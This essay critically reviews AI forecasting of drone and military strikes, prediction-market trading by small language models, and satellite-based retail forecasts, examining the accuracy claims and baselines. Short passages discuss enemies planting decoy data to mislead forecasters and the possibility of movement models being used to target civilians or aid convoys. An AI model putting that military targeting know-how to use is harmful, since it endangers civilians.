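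A model can learn the new pattern from new attacks, but it needs some nights of data, and the attacker may have changed again by then. Commanders can vary their placements at random so that the attacker can't count on any sector being empty. The commanders would then miss a few more drones on ordinary nights.

Adaptation also makes the model hard to evaluate. If the attacker stays away from sector A because three teams are waiting there, the forecast of 10 attacks looks wrong even though it protected the sector. Placing teams without the forecast on randomly chosen nights would allow a fair comparison, but commanders may not want to do this when lives are at stake. Tests on past data, such as those of Model No. 13, avoid that risk but can't show how an enemy would respond to the model's use, because the enemy in the old data wasn't responding to the model.

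### Missing and planted records

A model forecasts recorded attacks, which may differ from the attacks that took place. Suppose two sectors each suffer 10 attacks, but observers record 9 in the first and 5 in the second because the second has fewer sensors. The model will forecast 64% of future attacks in the first sector, although the true share is 50%. If the commander then sends more teams there and they report what they see, the records will become more lopsided and the error will grow.

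An enemy can also plant misleading data. A few weeks of cheap decoys over one sector would raise the attack counts there and draw defenders away from another. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) describes detecting hidden, poisoned or corrupted data as a critical technical challenge for forecasting conflict. In air defence, recording decoys separately and checking sudden changes against another source, such as radio intercepts, would help. But if the attacker mixes decoys with real strikes, the pattern is genuine, and no check of the records will show that it is meant to mislead.

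### Trusting the number too much

Even an accurate probability can mislead a busy commander. If the forecast chance of an attack on sector D is 5% every night and the nights are independent, the chance of at least one attack there within 30 nights is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. A commander who treats D as safe because the nightly figure is low, and leaves it undefended for a month, will probably be unprepared for an attack there.

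Major General Olivier Pernaudet, who leads work on adopting AI at NATO Allied Command Transformation, told the command that the aim is "to enhance human judgment, not replace it". That is sensible, but a commander can exercise judgment only with something to compare the forecast against. A coloured map of expected attacks, delivered a few minutes before a decision, provides little basis for comparison. It would be better to show a range for each sector, last week's forecasts beside the actual attacks, and the date of the newest data. Balakrishnan and colleagues similarly recommend that intelligence analysts treat a model's output as one data point to compare with others, not as a finished assessment.

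The danger may be greater with Model No. 32, because a ranked list of plans hides the uncertainty that a probability of 60% makes visible. The officer sees one plan above the other even if the top two are practically equal or a slight error in one estimate could reverse their order.

### The same method and civilians

Beech told NATO Allied Command Transformation that "the birds are now Russian forces" and that the underlying science had stayed the same. The remark shows how easily a model of movement can be applied to a new subject. Repair crews, aid convoys and civilians also have routines, and someone who wanted to harm them could use such a model to forecast where they will be.

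ACT stresses that its model analyses patterns of activity and does not track individuals. This protects privacy but does little for physical safety, because an attacker doesn't need to know who is in a convoy to attack it. Under the laws of war, deliberately attacking civilians or aid workers is a crime however the attacker predicts their movements.

It is harder to say how much a model would add to the danger. An observer can learn one convoy's timetable by watching the road. A model would be more useful for combining incomplete records from many places, so those are the records to protect. Aid agencies and power companies can delay publishing their movements and limit who sees the complete history. They may also need forecasts to keep their own crews away from likely attacks, and withholding the technology from everyone would take away that protection.

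### Readiness and supplies

Armies also use forecasts to maintain readiness, a unit's ability to act at short notice. A workshop that expects a certain number of engines to fail next month can order the parts now. Predicting engine failures is much closer to ordinary industrial forecasting than predicting attacks is. The army owns the machines and can record every failure, and ordering parts does not change how engines wear out.

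Attack forecasts can also improve supply. Suppose a depot wants enough interceptors for at least 95% of nights, and each attack uses one. If attacks are independent, it needs 28 interceptors on a night with a forecast average of 20 attacks, but only 9 when the average is 5. A depot that could not tell these nights apart would have to stock 28 every night to be equally safe on the busy ones. With a good forecast, it could lend 19 to another sector on quiet nights.

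Errors in readiness forecasts are usually less dangerous than errors in attack forecasts. A depot that stocks too many filters wastes money and one that stocks too few leaves vehicles idle, but neither mistake leaves a sector undefended overnight. Supply forecasts still need to be kept secret from the enemy, because they show when a unit will be short of ammunition or vehicles.

### Why wars are harder to forecast than drone attacks

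In April 2025, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They had studied the use of AI for strategic warning, which means telling a government early that a war, coup or similar shock may be coming. They reviewed three years of research and interviewed officials, academics and companies. Their report came from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, and a security centre at the UK's Alan Turing Institute.

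Balakrishnan and colleagues sort existing models by how far ahead they forecast. Some give countries a risk score for the coming years, some forecast the outcome of an expected event such as an election months ahead, and some predict the location of events within days or weeks. Model No. 13 resembles the last kind, which has a much easier task. Drone attacks happen every day and leave plenty of data, while wars and coups are rare. Balakrishnan and colleagues say that most collections of conflict data hold dozens or hundreds of samples at best, when tens of thousands would be ideal. They contrast this with weather forecasting, where even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms that forecasters understand well.

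Rarity also makes false alarms a much bigger problem. For example, an alarm might catch 90% of events and go off in 5% of the other cases. If a sector is attacked on half of all nights, the alarm gives 450 correct warnings and 25 false ones over 1,000 nights, so 95% of its warnings are correct. If a war breaks out in one country-week in a thousand, the same alarm catches 9 wars over 10,000 country-weeks but gives about 500 false warnings, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct.

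The other main obstacle the report identifies is that wars can depend on the decisions of a few people, who may be impulsive or deceptive. Even good classified intelligence often fails to reveal what a leader intends. According to the report, AI should therefore be better at tracking the conditions that make a conflict likely than at predicting the day it starts. Drone forecasts are less affected because they combine the decisions of many crews and commanders, though one order from a general could still change the pattern overnight.

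AI forecasters have improved a lot since April 2025, and the best have probably matched human superforecasters on ForecastBench. The report's assessment of the systems is therefore dated, but its explanation is less so. A stronger model can learn more from public news, but it cannot recover records that nobody kept or detect a decision that a leader has not yet made. Without the number of false alarms, the two successes the report cites are weak evidence for its claim that AI has clear advantages. They are a company's reportedly accurate predictions of Russia's 2022 invasion and Raven Sentry, a US military system that predicted Taliban attacks.

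Balakrishnan and colleagues expect a national warning system to be expensive, mainly because governments would have to collect and label data consistently, train staff and build the infrastructure. They argue that buying the cheapest workable tool will not achieve this. A capable forecasting model can still run on a $175 Raspberry Pi. The model is cheap because others have already paid for the observations it uses, which in Ukraine come from thousands of drones, sensors and soldiers reporting from the front every day.

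## A model trained on public news to forecast military strikes

News reports also provide a record of attacks, compiled at someone else's expense, and unlike Ukraine's battlefield data, they are open to anyone. In 2026 Lightning Rod, a company that trains forecasting models, announced an event forecaster, trained only on public news, that estimates the chance of particular military strikes. The company built it with Numinous, which runs a continuous forecasting contest. A typical question specifies an attacker, a target and a deadline, for example whether Ukrainian drones will hit a Russian refinery outside Samara by 29 May. The accuracy figures come from Lightning Rod, which sells access to its models.

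### From old news to training questions

A program goes through past news week by week and writes yes-or-no questions about what might happen next, using only what the press had reported by then. The answers come from later articles, so people don't need to label the data. Lightning Rod used thousands of these examples to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which means training the existing model further on a narrower task.

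Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, who all work at Lightning Rod, describe the general method. The model reasons its way through the same question several times, and each attempt ends in a probability *p*. The reward for an attempt is

log(*p*) if the event happened, and log(1 − *p*) if it did not

Suppose the model attempts the same question four times and gives chances of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% to an event that then happens. The rewards are −0.22, −0.51, −0.92 and −1.61, which average −0.81. Training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the two attempts above the average, and less likely to reason as it did in the two below. Training on a single question can reinforce worse forecasting, because an event with a true chance of 20% sometimes happens. Over thousands of questions, most of this luck averages out.

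Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 questions about many kinds of news. On 293 later questions from Metaculus, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better). A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, scored 0.211. Mantic, a separate forecasting company, also got better forecasts by training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. But *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on questions generated from news made a model worse, and that it improved only after the researchers selected the questions carefully.

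In the general method, another language model uses later news to determine the answer to each question, and the program discards questions it cannot settle with confidence. Relying on news is a weakness in wartime, when governments hide damage and attackers exaggerate it. If no outlet reports a strike, the training data will either record a "no" or omit the question. The model therefore learns to predict reported strikes, like a forecaster trained on incomplete military records. That suits someone betting on a contract that pays out according to news reports, but not a commander, who also needs to predict strikes that go unreported.

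### The test on 993 questions

Lightning Rod compared its strike forecaster with gpt-oss-120b, which had not been given the forecasting training, and with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, calculated over groups of forecasts with similar probabilities.

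| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Brier skill score (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike forecaster | 0.2205 | +11.8% | 0.0991 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2466 | +1.4% | 0.2055 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | 0.2580 | −3.2% | 0.2130 |

The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the baseline's. Lightning Rod does not state the baseline's score, but it follows from the table. The strike forecaster's row gives 0.2205 ÷ (1 − 0.118) = 0.25, which is the score for always answering 50%. The other two rows give the same result.

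Lightning Rod describes this baseline as guessing base rates, meaning the share of questions with the answer "yes". If that share is *r*, a forecaster who always answers *r* gets a Brier score of *r*(1 − *r*), which equals 0.25 only when half the answers are yes. The company has not published the share. If it was 30%, a forecaster who always answered 30% would have scored 0.21, better than all three models.

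Lightning Rod has used a harder baseline elsewhere. Its *Supply Chain Disruptions* reports a Brier score of 0.0791 and a skill score of 16.9% for another of its forecasters. These imply a baseline of about 0.095, which is what always answering about 11% would score if about 11% of the answers were yes. Mantic's results show how much the choice of baseline can matter. On its scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Its trained model scored 45.8, up from 38.6 before training, but always answering 18.8%, the share of yes answers in the previous contest, scored 22.3.

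Lightning Rod claims that its forecaster has 8.4 times the skill of GPT-5.4. This is 11.8% divided by 1.4%, and the ratio is large mainly because GPT-5.4 barely beat the baseline. If GPT-5.4's Brier score had been 0.2499, the same forecaster would have had nearly 300 times its skill. The company also reports that its forecaster's Brier score was 10.6% lower than GPT-5.4's, which is a much better summary. The strike forecaster scored about the same as someone would by always answering 67% or 33%, if the outcome they favoured happened about two times in three. To match GPT-5.4's score, that person would answer 56% or 44%, and the outcome they favoured would happen about 56% of the time.

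Much of the improvement may be in calibration. A user can correct a badly calibrated model by shifting each group of forecasts up or down until the group's average matches how often the events happened. This lowers the Brier score by the average squared gap between the two, which is at least the square of the average gap. GPT-5.4's average gap is 0.2055, so the correction would cut its score by at least 0.042, to 0.204 or less. The untrained gpt-oss-120b would reach 0.213 or less. Both scores are better than the strike forecaster's 0.2205.

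These estimates are slightly optimistic because the correction was fitted to the test questions, whereas a real user would have to fit it to earlier ones. Correction would also improve the strike forecaster's score, to 0.211 or lower. But the published figures don't show that training made the model better than GPT-5.4 at telling likely strikes from unlikely ones. They also undermine the company's claim that untrained models add no meaningful signal. If half the answers were yes, a corrected score of 0.204 would mean that GPT-5.4 already had a useful signal. If the share of yes answers was far from half, the baseline was too easy to beat.

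Chance could also explain part of the gap. Suppose the difference between the two models' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, which is only a guess. With 993 independent questions, the standard error would be about 0.01, well below the gap of 0.026. But several questions may depend on the same raid. If the questions came in groups of four, with the same result within each group, the test would have only about 250 independent results and the standard error would be about 0.02.

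### Who wants the forecasts

Marc Graczyk, founder and chief executive of Numinous, told Lightning Rod that "we're trading directly on Polymarket strike markets ourselves". Polymarket is a prediction market, and some of its contracts pay out if a particular strike happens by a set date. Graczyk also named commodities traders and financial institutions as users who would value the work.

In March 2026, Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan, Qatar's gas export complex, and removed close to 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. European gas futures rose 25% in one session. A forecast of that attack would have helped Qatar's air defence to prepare and a gas trader to buy early, and both could have used the same model and asked it the same question. Making the forecast public would have helped people working at the complex, but the trader could have profited only as long as other traders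 did not have it.

Numinous also offers forecasts to outside traders. *Numinous brings geopolitical forecasting data to OpenBB Workspace* (Figueiredo and Graczyk, 2026) describes an application that collects forecasts from more than 200 AI agents a day and ranks events by the gap between their combined forecast and the Polymarket price. It also describes a plan to link events to share prices. A large gap may mean that the market has mispriced an event or that the agents are wrong, and whether such models earn money depends on which is more common. OpenBB, the company that distributed the application, announced a month later that it had failed to build a sustainable business and would give its software away.

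Lightning Rod considers its paying users the best evidence for its models. Contestants at Numinous pay for their own computing, so they earn more with a model that is both accurate and cheap. Their use of the models is good evidence that the models are worth their price in that contest, but weaker evidence for the strike forecaster. In one contestant's program that the company published, the strike forecaster is used only for certain questions, alongside other models.

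Very little in the method is specific to war. According to Lightning Rod, a customer can change the search terms and examples to train a model that forecasts drug approvals, court rulings or interest rates instead.

### Cheap to use, but not low-power

The strike forecaster that Lightning Rod calls compact is small only compared with the largest commercial models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* says that gpt-oss-120b runs on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, a kind normally found in data centres. The model is too large for a phone or for the 8 GB Raspberry Pi that ran TiRex-2.

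The smallest practical machine for it may be a desktop computer made for AI. Classmethod's *NVIDIA DGX Spark first impressions* lists one at $3,999, with 128 GB of memory and a 170-watt power rating. In Ollama's *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance*, gpt-oss-120b read about 1,169 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on this machine and wrote about 41. At those speeds, reading 5,000 tokens of news and writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take 53 seconds and up to 9,000 joules, about 18,000 times the energy of a TiRex-2 update on the Pi. The 74 watt-hour power bank holds enough energy for about 30 such forecasts.

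SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a large operator can run the model on an H100, a data-centre GPU, for about $0.12 per million tokens. At that rate, a thousand forecasts of about 7,000 tokens each would cost about 84 cents, excluding the operator's profit and the cost of finding the news. A small trading firm or a defence ministry could therefore afford to run forecasts for every refinery and port in a region every morning.

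Contestants use the strike forecaster through Lightning Rod's online service, which gives the company more control over it than over models whose weights it publishes, such as *Trump-Forecaster*, a political forecaster also based on gpt-oss-120b. But a private copy with no internet connection would soon be relying on old news.

### The cost of training a smaller one

A much smaller model may forecast well enough. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on questions made from daily news matched gpt-oss-120b at forecasting.

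Training a model of this size takes little computing. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis released in June 2026, Amit Levy trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on one H100 GPU in two to three hours. A 14-billion-parameter model needed four H100s for 12 hours. Assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the smaller runs cost $6 to $9 each and the larger one cost $144. Failed runs, news summaries and the researcher's time would add to this, but a student could afford the computing.

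Levy's smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, made forecasts closer to Polymarket's prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. The larger models in the thesis did no better than the smallest. They all worked from a few paragraphs of news, and Levy concludes that this lack of information limited their performance. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved more than the small models did.

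The result is less useful for forecasting strikes than it may seem, because Levy rewarded the models for matching market prices. A price is a much steadier training signal than a single outcome, but most possible strikes have no market, and learning to copy prices doesn't show that a model can beat them. When Levy used actual outcomes instead, the models learned to answer 50% to every question. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports success with outcomes at 14 billion parameters, so size is not the only obstacle. Levy says in an October 2026 note that a known flaw in the training calculation weakened the thesis's outcome-based results. A cheap strike forecaster therefore looks feasible, and the harder part is likely to be preparing thousands of good questions with reliable answers.

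### What the forecaster adds for different forces

An armed force with its own intelligence would learn the least from a news-based forecaster. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military's Maven system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A force with such sources can often see an enemy preparing before newspapers report it. The forecaster would still give it a cheap way to check its own assessments, and could help it judge how much of its own plans an outsider might infer from public reports.

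The model would probably help least with the questions that intelligence services find hardest. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave language models the public news available at 11 moments early in the Iran war and asked them 42 questions that later events could settle. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics with many actors. Li and colleagues say the work is not for operational or military use. Lightning Rod's example questions mostly concern campaigns already under way, such as Ukraine's attacks on refineries, where last month's strikes are a good guide to this month's. Lightning Rod has not published separate scores for forecasting the first strike of a new war, which is much harder.

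A poorer state has more to gain, because it may have few analysts and no satellites. It would not need Lightning Rod. Yonatan Back, an Israeli product manager, used the language model Claude to build StrikeRadar, a public website that estimated the chance of a US strike on Iran from news, flight cancellations, weather and the movements of refuelling aircraft. He built it in six hours, according to ynet's *Israeli AI tool predicts likelihood of US strike on Iran in real time* (2026). Back told ynet that he had no coding background, though StrikeRadar's own page calls him a software developer. The short build time doesn't show whether the site's percentages are right, and its page says that the goal is not to predict the future.

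With the accuracy that Lightning Rod reports, the forecasts would give such a state only modest protection. Suppose the model forecasts a 67% chance of a strike in half of all weeks and a 33% chance in the other half, and strikes occur at those rates. If the state puts its air defences on alert only in the 67% weeks, it is on alert half the time and unprepared in a third of the weeks with strikes. If it chose half of all weeks at random instead, it would be unprepared in half of the weeks with strikes, on average. The forecasts would be most useful for cheap precautions, such as moving fuel out of an exposed depot.

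A state that depends on public news is also less able to notice when the news is wrong. One of Levy's questions was whether the 2025 ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break down by 11 July. A summary written by another language model misstated what had happened, and the trained forecaster answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%. An enemy could cause such errors by planting false stories, and a poorer state may have only other news reports to check those stories against.

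An armed group would benefit most from forecasts of when a government is about to strike it, but public news is a poor source for them. A few officials often plan such strikes in secret, and reporters may have little access to the areas where the group hides. A forecast of whether a strike will happen by a deadline days away also doesn't give the hour or exact place. The model would probably add little to what the group learns from its own lookouts. A group that wanted to profit from strike markets wouldn't need a forecast either, since it could bet on attacks it was about to carry out.

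## Small forecasting models that trade against prediction markets

A forecaster only somewhat better than a coin toss can still help a state with few analysts decide when to move its fuel. A trader needs one that is more accurate than the market price, which anyone can read for free. Cheap forecasters have matched the accuracy of some much larger models but not that of market prices, and most published trading tests ended in losses. The exceptions come mainly from simulations and from markets with little money in them.

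### A small model level with a large one

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The model has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, so it is cheap to run. As with the strike forecaster, the reward depended on how close each probability came to the outcome. This model also searched the web and read pages during training, so it could learn to do research as well as weigh evidence.

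On 265 later questions, the small model scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model from November 2025. Each forecast cost about $0.011, compared with $0.24 for Opus. The table of Brier scores (lower is better) includes two comparisons missing from the headline result.

| Forecaster | All 265 questions | The 104 questions priced between 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained small model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
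| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |

Always answering 50% would have beaten both models at no cost. Afifi and colleagues also scored each declined question as 0.25, so a model that declined every question would have ranked first.

The researchers kept only questions with a market price between 10% and 90%, which made the set hard. They also hid the price from the models to test how well they did research. Hiding the price is a reasonable way to compare models, but a trader can see it. When the models could see it too, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market's 0.189. A model that mostly copies the price will score about as well as the market, but it gives its owner no reason to trade.

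One published example shows how weak the model's research could be. The model had to estimate, as of 11 June 2026, the probability that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. Its notes listed as uncertain whether Trump would change his approach "if elected 2024". It answered 20%, and the forecast scored well because no meeting took place.

The model is cheap but too large for a Raspberry Pi. All 35 billion parameters have to be in memory, even though few are active at once. At half a byte each, they take up 17.5 GB, which is more memory than the largest Pi has, though a good desktop computer could hold them.

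### What one bet earns

Suppose a Kalshi contract pays 100 cents if an event happens. The midpoint between the buying and selling prices is 40 cents, and the spread is 2 cents, so a buyer pays 41 cents. Kalshi also charges a fee, which *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gives as 0.07 × *c* × (1 − *c*) dollars for a contract that costs *c* dollars. The fee here is 0.07 × 0.41 × 0.59 dollars, or 1.7 cents, which brings the total cost to 42.7 cents.

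If the model forecasts 46% and the buyer holds the contract until it settles, the expected gain is

46 − 41 − 1.7 = 3.3 cents

That is nearly 8% of the money at stake, a good return if the event is a few days away. But the return depends on the forecast being almost exactly right.

| True chance of the event | Average result per contract |
|---|---|
| 46% (the model is right) | +3.3 cents |
| 44% | +1.3 cents |
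| 42.7% | 0 |
| 41.2% | −1.5 cents |
| 40% (the market is right) | −2.7 cents |

An error of 3.3 percentage points removes the gain from this bet. The small model's calibration error was 12.8 points, about four times as large. Some of that error is chance, since each group of forecasts held only about 26 questions.

A careful trader would assume that the truth lies somewhere between the price and the forecast. Tao and colleagues tested a mixture with a 20% weight on the average forecast of four models and 80% on the price. It scored 0.179, slightly worse than the price alone at 0.176. In the example, a 20% weight on the model gives a probability of 41.2%, at which the bet loses money. At that weight, the model would have to disagree with the market by more than 13 points for the bet to be worth making.

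The Kelly criterion is a formula for the stake that makes a trader's money grow fastest in the long run. For a forecast *p* and a cost *q*, the trader stakes a share (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of the available money, which is 5.8% here. Cautious traders often stake a quarter of that in case the forecast is wrong. For a trader with $1,000, the smaller stake is about $14, which buys 34 contracts with a total expected gain of $1.12.

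With such small gains, the price of a forecast matters. If a trader finds one bet worth making in every ten questions, the ten forecasts cost 11 cents with the small model. With Opus 4.5 they cost $2.40, which is more than the bet is expected to earn. Web searches would add between 2 and 36 cents at the prices Tao and colleagues list. A cheap model can therefore make small markets worth examining, if its forecasts are good enough to trade on.

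### Results from trading tests

*Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a 2025 paper by Lightning Rod's Benjamin Turtel and others, simulated bets by a 14-billion-parameter model on past Polymarket questions. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade on their own from January to March 2026. In *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues used stored forecasts from a trading system they had built to calculate what different betting rules would have earned. In September 2026, Tao and colleagues simulated trades at prices they had recorded while the questions were still open.

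| Test | Sample | Return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 backtest | 1,265 questions, simulated | +12% | None given for the total |
| Zhang and colleagues, Kalshi | 6 models, 57 days, real money | −16.0% to −30.8% | None given |
| Zhang and colleagues, Polymarket | The same 6 models, 4 weeks, real money | −1.1% on average | None given |
| Wang and colleagues, best rule | 42 trades, simulated | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |
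| Wang and colleagues, larger sample | 132 trades, simulated | +5.9% | −4.5% to +16.1% |
| Tao and colleagues, held until settlement | 4 models, 214 to 278 trades each, simulated | −3.7% to −5.7% | All four include zero |
| Tao and colleagues, sold about two days later | The same trades | −10.9% to −13.8% | Three of the four are entirely below zero |

The returns for Zhang and colleagues are shares of the whole account, and the others are shares of the money staked.

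Tao and colleagues used a rule that buys $1 of whichever side the model favours whenever its forecast differs from the price by more than five points. Every model lost money on average, but the intervals are wide. GPT-5.6 Terra's interval when it held its bets, for example, runs from a 29% loss to a 19% gain. Gemini 3.8 Flash also chose its own trades with the price in view. It lost 5.4 cents per dollar, which again was not significantly different from zero. These results leave open whether the models can make money, but they give no reason to expect a profit.

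The real-money losses were much larger on Kalshi than on Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues gave the models a fixed list of Kalshi markets, and between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets were about the weather. The test therefore mostly shows that general-purpose language models were bad at betting on temperatures. Losses on Polymarket were smaller partly because some models hardly traded. One made no trades and another made 18.

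The Kalshi accounts also show that a short record can be misleading. By 6 February, after 17 days of correct predictions, an early version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5%. On 11 February it lost 9% within hours, when several related bets settled against it together. By 9 March it was down 20%, so someone who had copied its trades because of its early gains would have lost money.

Wang and colleagues report the only profit with an interval above zero. Their forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, so the profit depended on which forecasts they ignored and how much they staked on the rest. Staking in proportion to the disagreement with the market lost 55.5% on the same forecasts, because the largest disagreements were often the model's worst mistakes. The rule that earned 15.9% filtered out some trades and staked a quarter of the Kelly amount on the others. This is useful evidence that betting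 rules matter, but it is weak evidence that the profit would last. The larger sample used fixed $10 stakes, so it did not test the profitable rule, and its interval includes a loss. The system's live profit was $53.92 over 20 predictions, which is too few to tell skill from luck.

The 2025 backtest has a different weakness, which is that its simulated prices seem to have been too easy to beat. The trained model scored worse than the market (0.190 versus 0.151) but still made a $52 profit on $433 of bets. This is possible if the model's errors differ from the market's, and almost all of the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. But every model in the test made money, including the one without forecasting training, even when it had to bet on every question.

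In the paper, the average profit was 4.1 cents per bet after an assumed one cent for fees and other trading costs. Zhang and colleagues report that spreads are often 2 to 5 cents. Half of a 5-cent spread plus a fee like Kalshi's would raise the cost to about 4 cents and leave a profit of about 1 cent.

Newer live results are no better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 AI agents that traded their users' own money in cryptocurrencies for 21 days, and a later group that mostly made simulated trades until August. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move, and the later group lost money. Models have improved since the Prediction Arena test, but GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released at the end of September, still did worse than the market on Tao and colleagues' questions, scoring 0.208 against 0.176 (lower is better).

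### Why backtests look better than live trading

A backtest is only fair if the model can't find out what happened. Researchers usually exclude pages published after the forecast date from searches, but this often fails. A sports site may rewrite a match preview as a match report and keep the original date. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches for 60 questions after the events, with date filters on. Results from one search service, Exa, almost revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with those results, compared with 0.224 with results saved before the events. A trading backtest run this way would show a large profit that no live trader could earn.

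A model may also have memorized the outcome during training. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes a test in which two GPT-6 models were given only a Polymarket question, its event and its end date. They marked the outcome as known for most of the markets in the test period, and about 98% to 99% of those answers were correct. Afifi and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions that resolved after the release of the model they trained.

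A simulated order always goes through, but Zhang and colleagues report that the exchange often rejected their models' live orders because nobody was offering contracts at the price. The orders that do go through may be the worse ones because of adverse selection, as a trader who knows that a contract is overpriced is especially willing to sell it.

The price can move against the buyer after the purchase. In Tao and colleagues' test, when a model's forecast differed from the market price, the price tended to move further from the forecast. This helps explain why selling after two days lost more than waiting for the outcome. Selling early also means paying the fee and half the spread a second time.

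### Private data or neglected markets

One explanation for these results is that prices already contain most public information, so a trader can profit only by knowing something others don't. In cases where the models did much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models lacked as to information they misread. For one new album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000. The market put a 99% chance on sales of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. The useful evidence in such cases was in sales trackers, streaming counts and data dashboards, which the searches did not cover.

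The better-informed traders may have used data they paid for or knew where to find, rather than secret information. The owner of a cheap model could also buy or find such data. Reading the news faster is less promising. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), AI agents that traded shares picked the right kind of news but acted too late to profit from it, and they earned as much without headlines. People who know about an event in advance still have the surest advantage.

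The other possibility is that cheap models can profit in markets that few people watch. The best evidence comes from *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026), which compares Kalshi's prices with public forecasts for the 2024 US elections. In the national presidential race, Kalshi was more accurate than every forecast based on polls, and a trader who followed any of those forecasts would have lost money. But in 24 contracts on House of Representatives seats, with combined trading of less than $250,000, the polling site FiveThirtyEight's model was more accurate than Kalshi (0.192 against 0.241, where lower is better), and a trader who followed the model would have made a profit.

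FiveThirtyEight's forecast was free to read, so no private data was needed. But the result covers only 24 contracts in one election, and House races often swing together, so the effective sample is even smaller. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, provides contrary evidence. It found that markets with wide spreads had smaller forecasting errors than others, which it attributes to specialists setting the prices there. Another explanation is that some of those markets are on easier questions, since even a small market will accurately forecast an event that is almost certain.

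Basketball allows a more precise test because every score is public the moment it happens. In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, Angelini and De Angelis (2026) compared Kalshi's prices during 1,438 NBA games with a statistical model of each team's chance of winning. When the model's probability rose by 10 points in a minute, the price rose by only about 6.4 points in that minute, then made up part of the difference over the next several minutes. After important plays, prices took longer to adjust in markets with little trading. A small computer could easily run such a model. But Angelini and De Angelis found no simple way to profit after accounting for the bid-ask spread, which suggests that prices can stay slightly wrong because correcting them costs more than it earns.

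Language models sometimes forecast an outcome correctly before the market price reflects it. Tao and colleagues asked models whether a new release would get a review score above 90 on the site Metacritic. Scores above 90 appeared the day after the release, and all the models raised their forecasts sharply while the price was still below 50%. The question resolved yes. The researchers chose this case because it was the largest correct change in any forecast, so it shows that such opportunities exist but not how common they are.

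Even a real opportunity in a neglected market may be worth very little. A market with few outstanding offers is said to have a *thin order book*. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that a few trades can move the price a long way in such a market. Suppose the model's 46% estimate in the earlier example is right, but sellers offer only 100 contracts at 41 cents, 100 at 43 and 100 at 46. After fees, the first hundred earn $3.31 on average and the second hundred earn $1.28, for a total of about $4.60. The third hundred lose money.

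A forecaster that costs a cent per question could look for thousands of these opportunities, and this seems the most plausible way for a cheap model to make money. The income would probably be modest, and it would shrink as others did the same. Afifi and colleagues have published their training questions and software, so competitors can build on them. But traders who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep it secret, so published tests probably leave out the most successful methods. The founder who told Alexander about a huge profit on Kalshi may have found such a method.

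For most people who try this, the larger risk is losing their own money. On Kalshi in 2024, traders with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the money traded and had the highest returns, while people who traded only once had the lowest, according to Crane and Strumpf. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) argues that most users end up betting against professionals. A hobbyist with a one-cent forecaster would face the same professionals, many of whom can afford better data and run the same model.

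## Share trading on satellite images and faster price forecasts

A trader with better data can profit from a very simple forecast. Sam Walton, founder of the US retailer Walmart, used to fly over car parks and count the cars to see how his stores were doing. In 2011, RS Metrics began selling investors similar counts from satellite images, updated daily. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's records on 44 large US retailers to study who gained from the counts and who lost.

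### Counting cars from space

The forecast needs little more than division. Katona and colleagues divided the number of parked cars by the number of spaces across all stores with images from both the current quarter and the same quarter a year earlier. At 1,210 Target stores in the third quarter of 2016, an average of 156,977 cars occupied 595,340 spaces. This fill rate of 26.4% was about 2% lower than the 26.9% of a year earlier.

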